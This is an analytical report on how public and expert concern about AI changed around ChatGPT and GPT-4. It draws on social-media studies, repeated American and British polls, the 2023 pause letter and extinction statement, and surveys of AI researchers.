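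Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that newcomers changed the tone and that early users did not change their minds. The claim about newcomers is well supported, but the one about early users is less secure because the main test gives each user a single average score, which would hide any change of mind. Miyazaki and colleagues came closer to measuring individual change. For 3,000 users, they compared tweets tagged as being about AI in the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned one of the new tools. More of the users posted about AI afterwards, but the average tone of those posts did not shift.

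### Weibo before and after GPT-4

Chinese users discussed ChatGPT heavily despite restrictions on using it in China. Tian, Tong and colleagues (*Last Week with ChatGPT*, 2023) gathered 145,219 posts from the microblogging site Weibo between 30 November 2022 and 4 May 2023. By their count, ChatGPT drew about 16 times as many posts a month as Ernie Bot, the leading Chinese alternative. Their totals work out to about 860 posts a day before GPT-4's release and 1,070 after it, a rise of roughly a quarter.

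Weibo posts were less enthusiastic than Twitter posts. Of the posts about ChatGPT and education, 2.3% were positive and 15% negative before GPT-4, compared with 4.4% and 12.2% afterwards. Negative posts about exams and cheating fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. In posts about AI in general, the neutral share fell, which Tian and colleagues interpret as users forming opinions in both directions. The word "safe" also became more common in these posts, which they take as a sign of worry, though people can also use the word in praise.

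Tian and colleagues suggest that the tone of Weibo posts improved after GPT-4's release because the model performed better. But only 5,780 of the 24,647 users who posted after the release had appeared in the data before it, so the tone may have improved because different people were posting. The researchers also selected posts by keywords such as "homework" and "cheating", so their percentages don't describe Weibo as a whole.

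### Why attention could soar without alarm

People mostly treated ChatGPT as something to use. Miyazaki and colleagues extracted 93,623 requests from screenshots of chats that users had posted. Requests for rap lyrics, translations, role-playing games, poems and recipes were among the largest groups. Tweets about such playful uses tended to be positive, while those about Covid-19 or the nature of AI models were less so. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write rhymes may be astonished by it without feeling threatened.

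The topics people discussed were similarly practical. Koonchanok and colleagues' lists of the five most common topics each month include search engines, education, marketing and rival chatbots. In April 2023 the leading topic was Italy, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT. Extinction is not on any month's list, even for March and May, when the letters appeared. The lists could have missed some discussion of extinction, because nearly half the tweets fitted no topic and the researchers set aside a large general category about AI and ChatGPT. Of the potentially controversial topics they examined, only cybersecurity and jobs drew mainly negative tweets in the first 12 weeks.

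Some of the new attention was advertising. After ChatGPT's release, the words that most distinguished tweets tagged "AI" included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. Miyazaki and colleagues traced a rise in positive sentiment in early 2023 to such posts.

Newspaper coverage was more negative than the tweets. Baumgartner and Jones found that added attention to a problem is usually negative, which fits the news coverage fairly well, but many people on Twitter were discussing a product that they had not yet decided was a problem. Tone is also a poor measure of concern. A teacher may praise ChatGPT's lesson plans and still fear what AI will do to her pupils' prospects, and only a survey would measure both opinions.

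### Who is missing

Twitter's users are younger than average, and people who work with technology are more common there than manual workers. Rauchfleisch and colleagues could identify an occupation for fewer than a third of those who tweeted. Most of the tweets were in English, and Google Trends captures little of mainland China, where the government blocks Google. None of these sources covers private conversation, or people who worried about AI but never searched or posted.

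Ryazanov and colleagues left subscription sites, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, out of their news study, a gap that matters more for policy. They chose free sites to capture what the wider public reads, but they acknowledge that specialist and subscription titles may shape expert debate just as much. Their figures therefore provide little evidence of what officials were reading in the spring of 2023.

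Researchers would also struggle to repeat the Twitter studies for later releases. Koonchanok and colleagues had to stop at June 2023 because Twitter changed its data access rules.

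## When did public concern about AI rise, and by how much?

Two polls from early 2023 cannot be compared to show whether opinion about AI changed, because they worded the question differently. In January, Monmouth University (2023) found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) put the figure at 48%. Optimism is unlikely to have grown fivefold in three months while coverage of AI's dangers was growing. Monmouth University's interviewers described computers that could think for themselves and offered three answers by telephone, while Rethink Priorities used an online form with finer gradations of good and harm.

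Pollsters have to ask the same question more than once to date a change in opinion, and few have done so about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and still found mixed evidence on whether people were becoming more positive or more negative. It listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. The few existing series are enough to date the largest rise in Americans' concern to within about seven months.

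### The jump of 2023

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in the survey of 12–18 December 2022 to 52% in the survey of 31 July to 6 August 2023. These figures come from the Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation that has asked the question six times. Respondents can also answer that they are more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share was 37% in November 2021, and it has changed little since the 2023 survey, at 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so comparisons with that year are slightly less exact.

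Pollsters question a sample and not the whole population, so each figure may be off by some amount, called the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for its December 2022 survey of 11,004 adults, so the one-point change from 2021 is too small to count as a rise. The next survey, described in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), had 11,201 respondents and so a similar margin. The margin for the difference between the two surveys is about 2 points (the square root of 1.4² + 1.4²), far less than the observed difference of 14 points. Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at the centre, told TechNewsWorld (2023) that this was "a notable shift in public opinion".

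The rise therefore happened in the 32 weeks between 18 December 2022 and 31 July 2023. Concern was at the same level in the June 2026 survey (3,488 respondents, margin of error 1.8 points) as three years earlier, although DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos Preview had come out in between.

The December survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release and found no increase in concern. This rules out instant public alarm, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT had no effect, because many respondents had probably not heard of it yet. Even in late January, only 60% of Americans told Monmouth University that they had heard of products like ChatGPT. The December questionnaire, reproduced in Pew Research Center (2023), also described AI as something that learns human tasks such as "recognizing speech or pictures", which would not have brought a chatbot to mind.

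Monmouth University's poll weakly suggests that the rise had not begun by the end of January. In that poll, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015. But it had only 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points, so it could have missed a modest increase. If the rise came later, it coincided with GPT-4, the March open letter and the May statement on extinction risk, and two surveys 32 weeks apart cannot separate their effects.

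Most of the net movement came from people who had been ambivalent. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%. These are net figures, so more people may have changed their views, in both directions. Measuring individual change requires a panel survey, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026), which interviewed the same 1,241 people in early and mid-2026.

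Awareness of AI grew over the same months, but that alone does not explain the rise in concern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%. In December, people who had heard a lot were the least worried, with 31% more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. If each group had kept its December level of concern, the spread of awareness would have left the overall share who were more concerned than excited at about 37%. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. What people heard about AI in 2023 worried them more than what they had heard before.

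The question measures how many people are more concerned than excited, but not how concerned they are. People who already chose that answer had no way to report greater concern, so concern may have deepened during the flat years after 2023 without changing the results.

### Rising among the young, falling in middle age

The steady total since 2023 also hides two large shifts in opposite directions among age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age, and the table gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

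| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

In 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Since then it has risen by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the decline among those aged 50 to 64, because it continued through three successive surveys.

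Among adults under 30, concern rose 16 points after August 2024, as large an increase as any group's in 2023. But the rise took almost two years and continued from one survey to the next, which looks more like a slow trend than a reaction to a particular release.

Jobs are an obvious explanation, but people can expect AI to reduce jobs without becoming more worried about it overall. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69% to 72%, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56% to 47%. This may be partly because many of them will have retired before the 20 years are up, though the over-65s remain the most concerned group.

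### Britain: a slow rise, then a faster one

British polls go back further. The polling company YouGov has given Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick up to three as the most likely. In the first poll, on 11–12 September 2016, six months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, only 5% of 1,581 respondents chose robots or AI (Field, 2016, *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes*). On 21–23 January 2022, 7% of 1,747 respondents did (YouGov, 2022). By mid-2023 the share was 17%, and AI was the only cause on the list chosen more often than in February 2022 (YouGov, 2023).

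AI's ten-point increase was smaller than the rise for nuclear war on the same list. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the share who chose nuclear war went from 43% to 61%, while YouGov found the other causes effectively unchanged. AI's increase took up to 15 months, though it more than doubled the original figure. Living through Covid-19 hardly affected the share who named a pandemic, which was 27% in 2016 and 30% in January 2022, a difference YouGov put within the margin of error.

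The 2023 poll took place on 31 May and 1 June, immediately after leading AI researchers and executives published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Field 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). Respondents had just been reading headlines about AI extinction risk, so some of the increase may have been short-lived, and some of it reflects a warning rather than a capability shock. Even so, AI remained well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%), and Britons were no more likely than a year earlier to expect extinction in their own lifetime.

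YouGov also asked whether the government should prepare realistic contingency plans for each threat. For robots and AI, 27% said yes in 2016 and 64% in 2023. Almost half of this 37-point rise came before ChatGPT existed. Support had reached 43% in January 2022, a rise YouGov described as the biggest change in the poll since 2016, and the 2023 report implies 44% by February 2022. Support therefore rose 17 points in the first five and a half years and 20 points in the next 15 months.

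Support grew by about 3 points a year before ChatGPT and by about 16 points a year afterwards. The earlier growth has no obvious trigger. AlphaGo's victory in Seoul came before the 2016 poll, and few people outside the field noticed GPT-2 or GPT-3. Demand for government planning was also increasing for some other threats, including pandemics. Support for planning for AI looks like a slow trend that sped up, whereas Pew Research Center's American series was flat before ChatGPT. Growth may have sped up less sharply than it appears from the averages, because there was no poll between 2016 and 2022 and the trend could have steepened before ChatGPT's release.

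Even at the time of the extinction statement, Britons associated AI more with everyday effects than with catastrophe. When asked in spring 2023 what came to mind first, 52% mentioned everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, and 17% mentioned AI's apocalyptic potential. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found nearly the same split, 50% and 18%, that autumn, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

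### How many Americans fear extinction?

In the United States, worry that AI could threaten human survival had grown before GPT-4's release. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found that 44% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten humanity's existence. The poll surveyed 1,005 people from 30 March to 2 April 2015, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. When Monmouth repeated the question on 26–30 January 2023, 55% were worried, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%. The 11-point rise in overall worry exceeds the combined margin of error of about 6.5 points.

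These two polls are almost eight years apart, so the increase may have happened at any time from the spring of 2015 to the ninth week after ChatGPT's release. It did, however, precede GPT-4 and the open letters. Opinion on AI's more ordinary effects did not change. In both polls, nearly three quarters of respondents said that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy, and just over half said they would harm people's quality of life. In 1987, another pollster had found that 39% expected more harm than good, close to the figures for 2015 and 2023. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%, but those people were about as worried for humanity's survival as everyone else.

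A second American series began a few weeks after GPT-4's release. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics on social media and in the press objected to the questions that came before this one. YouGov had first asked respondents whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in its development, and the pause question quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The final question also seemed to assume that AI could end humanity.

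YouGov then ran a revised poll of 1,000 citizens on 7–11 April. It moved the pause question to the end, asked about eight other causes of extinction alongside AI, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions had not inflated it. But AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion.

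In the revised poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race when asked before any cause was mentioned, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI causing it. Anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also be worried that humanity will end, so the general figure should be at least as high. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern about it. The 46% is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans were thinking about the danger unprompted.

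Rethink Priorities tried to measure that directly by questioning 2,444 American adults online later in April and adjusting the answers to match the national population. About 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. About 9% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50 years.

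Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, but only 9% said they thought so themselves. The common-knowledge argument would suggest that worried Americans each believed they were alone, which should have made the guesses too low. The survey gives no sign that ordinary Americans underestimated how many others were afraid, although some respondents may have hidden their own worry, as the researchers acknowledge, and legislators may be more guarded than the public.

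Later polls with the extinction question show concern falling and then recovering. In November 2023, YouGov found that 43% of 1,989 respondents were very or somewhat concerned. Between 27 November and 3 December 2024, the figure was 36% of 1,110 adults, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reports 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June 2025; the June poll had a sample of 1,112 and a margin of error of 4 points. The fall from the earlier 46% to 36% is too large to be sampling error, and the 6-point rise in 2025 is only just too large.

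The fall in concern is hard to reconcile with the idea that public worry grows a little with every advance, because capabilities did not decline in 2024. It fits Downs's issue-attention cycle better, if April 2023 was a moment of alarm that faded. However, this series has no poll from before GPT-4, so it can't show whether concern in 2024 was still higher than in 2022.

In YouGov's revised poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Familiarity with AI may therefore not reassure people, but the difference could also reflect age, because younger people were much more worried in this poll and may use AI more. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was just as wide for alien invasions and asteroid impacts, so some of it reflects how young people answer questions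 about extinction of any kind. Monmouth University's telephone poll, conducted ten weeks earlier, found older Americans more worried about AI than younger ones. Because the two results conflict, neither poll is a safe basis for claims about which generation feared extinction more.

### Other surveys on either side of ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swiss study that asked about particular uses of AI instead of general feelings. The study surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as pricing insurance, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. Averaged across the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share saying that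 only a human should decide, without any help from AI, rose from 18% to 26%.

The Swiss respondents became less willing to accept AI in jobs that have little to do with chatbots. Baumann and colleagues had told them to think of existing systems such as voice assistants and facial recognition, not the superhuman machines of films like *Terminator*. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, and AI's share of Swiss news coverage had tripled. People seem to have extended their reaction to chatbots to other kinds of AI. University graduates' views stayed fairly stable while less educated people became more critical, and acceptance fell more widely among women than among men. The surveys were 17 months apart, and the researchers claim only that the change was associated with the boom in AI products, not that ChatGPT caused it.

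The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies the moral standing of animals and AI, asked 1,232 American adults 86 questions in November and December 2021, and asked a separate sample of 1,169 the same questions between April and June 2023. The institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) reports significant increases in how threatening people found AI and in support for banning technologies that might lead to sentient AI. The 2023 respondents also expected sentient AI sooner than the 2021 respondents had, a change that a demonstration of new abilities might produce. Moral concern for AI systems rose too, so people did not simply become more hostile.

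Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) compared polls from 2021 and 2023 and found that the share of adults who saw more positives than negatives in AI had fallen from 48% to 38%. Adults' knowledge of AI and how much contact they thought they had with it did not change over those two years. Both American comparisons have gaps of about a year and a half or more between polls, so they cannot date the jump in concern as precisely as Pew Research Center's surveys do. But they make it less likely that the 2023 jump was a quirk of one question.

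### New rises in 2025 and early 2026

Some measures of concern started to climb again in 2025. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, could have contributed to the increase by March. It is a poor explanation for the increase between April and June, since no comparably famous model was released that spring.

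Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found further increases over the following year. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March 2026, repeating questions from April 2025. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. The table combines the main results with figures from the trend tables of Quinnipiac University (2026).

| Opinion | April 2025 | March 2026 |
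|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| I am worried that AI may make my own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | 30% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

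Part of this change came from people forming an opinion. The share with no opinion about AI's effect on their daily lives fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Across the country as a whole, AI use increased along with pessimism. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% a year later.

Developers released stronger models throughout that year, but none caused a public sensation like ChatGPT's. Claude Mythos Preview came out two weeks after the March poll, so it cannot have affected the results. Half of the respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, so people may have been responding to many advances over time. That would resemble the policy windows in DeLeo and colleagues' review that opened as experience of a problem built up. But the largest increase in the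 table was in expected job losses, which people can also learn about from employers, relatives and the news without noticing any new model.

Many Americans became uneasy about AI in 2023 without feeling that it threatened their own livelihoods. Worry about their own jobs seems to have spread only after mid-2025. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4, 24% of workers told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI making their jobs obsolete. The share was slightly lower in April 2025 and rose after that. In each of four YouGov polls between July 2023 and June 2025, about 35% of workers were concerned about losing their jobs or hours.

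The new increases conflict with Pew Research Center's figures for people more concerned than excited about AI, which were 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% a year later. Sampling may explain some of the difference, because YouGov selects respondents from a panel that people volunteer to join, while Pew recruits its panel from random samples of households. But Quinnipiac University also samples at random, by telephone, and found a clear rise. The wording of the questions is a more likely reason, because people who already felt more concerned than excited in 2023 could later conclude that AI would hurt their children's schooling or the job market and still give Pew the same answer.

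## Why did the open letters on AI risk come in spring 2023?

In the months when Americans' concern about AI rose most, some of the field's best-known figures began to warn about it in public. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause in AI training is dated 22 March. On 1 May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The order of events suggests that GPT-4 set off the warnings, but many of the organisers had been worried for years, and the release may only have given them a good moment to speak.

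### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, oversight of large computing facilities, and legal liability for harm. It did not call for withdrawing existing products or stopping AI research in general.

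*Pause Giant AI Experiments* relied heavily on the pace of progress to make its case. It said that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and that laboratories had spent recent months in an "out-of-control race". The complaint about a race covered more than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that companies had rushed to launch similar products since ChatGPT's release.

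The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it became public on 29 March (Kahn, 2023), including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of the company behind Stable Diffusion. By 2024 the total had passed 30,000 (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024). The total is a poor guide to expert opinion, because the Future of Life Institute invited anyone to sign through its website. The institute also admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that pranksters had added false names after someone shared the letter early. The most important scientific signatory was probably Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He signed on 29 March (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*).

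Within days, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, issued another warning. One of them, Metz reported in *The New York Times*, was Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which was then building OpenAI's technology into its products.

The May statement was 22 words long. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They mentioned no model, set no deadline and made no claim about how fast AI was improving. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who signed. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists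 David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, and professors at Chinese universities. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so its list is more reliable than the one from March.

Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the March letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the May statement short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted it. Its brevity also made it easier to sign, because it did not call for a halt to training. A chief executive who signed the March letter would have had to stop training larger models or explain why not.

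### When did the drafting begin?

If the Future of Life Institute had planned its letter before GPT-4 came out, GPT-4 cannot have been the original cause. The institute's account covers who wrote the letter but not when they started. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

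Work on the letter must have finished after GPT-4's release, because its central demand uses GPT-4 as the threshold and its footnotes cite OpenAI's technical report on the model and an early study of it, both from March 2023. The work may have started before the release. The letter also quotes a February statement on AGI in which OpenAI said that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power. Its response is "That point is now." Eight days is enough to write a short letter, but it is not long to also consult several outside experts.

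The footnotes also show that the case for danger had existed for years, and that GPT-4 provided the new evidence that machines were capable enough for it to matter. The letter cites twelve works to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. Eleven are older than ChatGPT, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under human control. The other is a 2023 paper on jobs. The letter cites only the two documents about GPT-4 to support its claim that AI was becoming competitive with people.

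Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave a similar explanation six months later to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He recalled that most experts had recently thought it would take decades for a machine to master language well enough to fool a person, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". He also believed that people already had "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" which they were afraid to voice. He mainly wanted to make them feel safe voicing it, and had never expected an immediate pause.

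The origins of the May statement are less clear. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that he initiated it in 2023, but did not give a month. The organisers showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached employees at the large laboratories. By the time they published it, the March letter and Hinton's resignation had been widely reported. Those warnings may have influenced the signatories as much as any model did.

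### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton had worked on neural networks for half a century before he came to fear them. He told Metz that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He had considered networks trained on text a powerful way to handle language, but inferior to the human way. According to Metz, Hinton's view changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data. WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

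PaLM, a language model built by Google, impressed Hinton most. He made up a joke and asked PaLM why it was funny, and it gave him a clear explanation. For years he had used this as a kind of test, telling people that AI would not pass it for a long time. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus in *The Spectator*, adding that he had previously "kind of ignored the existential threat". PaLM also undermined his assumption that software would need to become much more complex, and more like a brain, before it became much more capable. He now suspected that what happens inside these systems might be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

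Hinton had chosen the joke test before any machine passed it, which helps explain how something so small could change his mind about human survival. Yudkowsky had complained that people explain away each new feat after they see it, but that is harder to do when they have set the test themselves.

Hinton's experience supports the idea that a demonstration can persuade someone when argument did not. It gives less support to the idea that a public release did the persuading. Hinton worked at Google, and the company's PaLM model shocked him some months before GPT-4 came out. Outside developers could not use PaLM until March 2023, and most people had never tried it.

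Hinton told Metz that until 2022 Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology and had held back systems that might do harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which threatened Google's main business, and Google hurried to release its own. Hinton thought this competition might be impossible to stop. In April he told Google that he was resigning. He signed neither of the open letters published that spring before he left, because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there, so his absence from the March list doesn't show that he was unconcerned. He was 75, and his age was also part of his reason for leaving, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

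Bengio's explanation refers more directly to systems that the public could use. In a blog post in April 2023 he wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that progress in AI had since accelerated unexpectedly. He argued that systems like GPT-4 could now pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. In July he told a United States Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take a few decades or only a few years. By then he had also told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, according to the New Statesman.

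Both men gave their accounts afterwards, and people can make the history of their own opinions sound neater than it was. But neither had an obvious reason to invent his account, since their reputations rested on the technology they were warning about, and Hinton had given up his job.

### People who were already worried

Many other signatories had not changed their minds. Musk had warned in 2014 that something "seriously dangerous" might happen in AI within five years, or ten at most. Tegmark had published a book on advanced AI in 2017. Krueger told the parliamentarians that he was already worried about extinction when he went to study under Bengio, and had talked about it at every opportunity since.

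Even Krueger, one of the people behind the letters of 2023, formed his view partly because of a leap in capability. In *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), he recalled that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. That year he learned about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from Hinton's online lectures, and concluded that it might produce superintelligent machines within a few decades. The advances of 2012 influenced him although few people outside the field noticed them.

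People who had long worried about AI risk mostly say that few others would discuss it. Krueger said that for most of his time in the field, extinction was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. He had hoped that the experts had good reasons for their calm, but found that hardly any of them had thought about the question. Even in spring 2023, he could point to a recent press conference at which the White House press secretary had laughed when a reporter asked about extinction.

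Hendrycks told Roose that the May statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed there were "only a handful of doomers". The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), also says that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The announcement in *Statement on AI Extinction* expresses the hope of moving extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

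Yudkowsky described this common-knowledge problem in 2017, and the organisers set out to solve it. Even if GPT-4 was evidence of danger, people who said so could still be ridiculed. A list of signatures could protect them because each signatory could see who else had signed. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that ordinary Americans had, if anything, overestimated how many others expected extinction, so the silence seems to have been more a problem within the profession than among the public.

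Organisers have an interest in claiming that a silent crowd agrees with them. Surveys of researchers offer a check on that claim.

### Did AI researchers in general change their minds?

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts repeated their survey of published AI researchers in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and again in October 2023, after both letters. They reported the later results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each date in the table is the year by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the development.

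| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations are fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 69% | 70% |

The expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. It had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though GPT-3 came out in that period, so researchers did not revise their forecasts sharply after every advance. The two dates for 2023 are still 69 years apart, so neither deserves much trust by itself. The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the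 same and both dates moved in the same direction.

The median probability of disaster did not change. One explanation is that most researchers don't think AI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner. Another is that people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, like 1, 5 or 10%, so the median can stay at 5% while many individual answers shift a little. The surveys can't separate these explanations because they did not follow the same people over time. Grace and colleagues also drew their 2023 sample from more conferences and journals than before, and only about 15% of the people they contacted replied.

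The unchanged figures partly support Hendrycks, because they show that researchers at large were worried before ChatGPT. Half of those who answered the survey in 2022 already put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more, though almost nobody in the profession was signing statements about it. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then stopped rising. The events of 2023 did more to change researchers' predictions of when advanced AI would arrive than their views of how dangerous it would be. Hinton was unusual in changing his mind about both.

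### The critics

Researchers whose work the March letter cited were the quickest to attack it. The first entry in its footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author on the harms of large language models. The title refers to the idea that such models string words together by probability without understanding them. Gebru objected that the letter used the paper to support a warning about "human-competitive intelligence", although the paper treats such claims about language models as a source of harm. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and favoured the priorities of the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

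In a joint reply on 31 March, the paper's authors argued that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with automated systems today. They wanted regulators to require openness about training data and to protect the workers whose labour the systems exploit. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter also cites, told Reuters that AI could worsen the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

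Tegmark answered that citing someone implies only that the person cited endorses the sentence. This is a weak reply to Gebru, because she rejected that sentence. The institute had a better answer to the charge of neglecting present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation and concentration of economic power among its concerns, and noted that it had supported the European Union's AI Act. The letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs also come before its question about losing control of civilisation.

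Other critics suspected commercial motives. Musk was starting an AI company that spring, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute. A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI in place while rivals caught up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting. The suspicion about the companies that signed in May is that the warning helped them rather than their rivals. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported government licences for the largest models, which could burden small competitors more than OpenAI.

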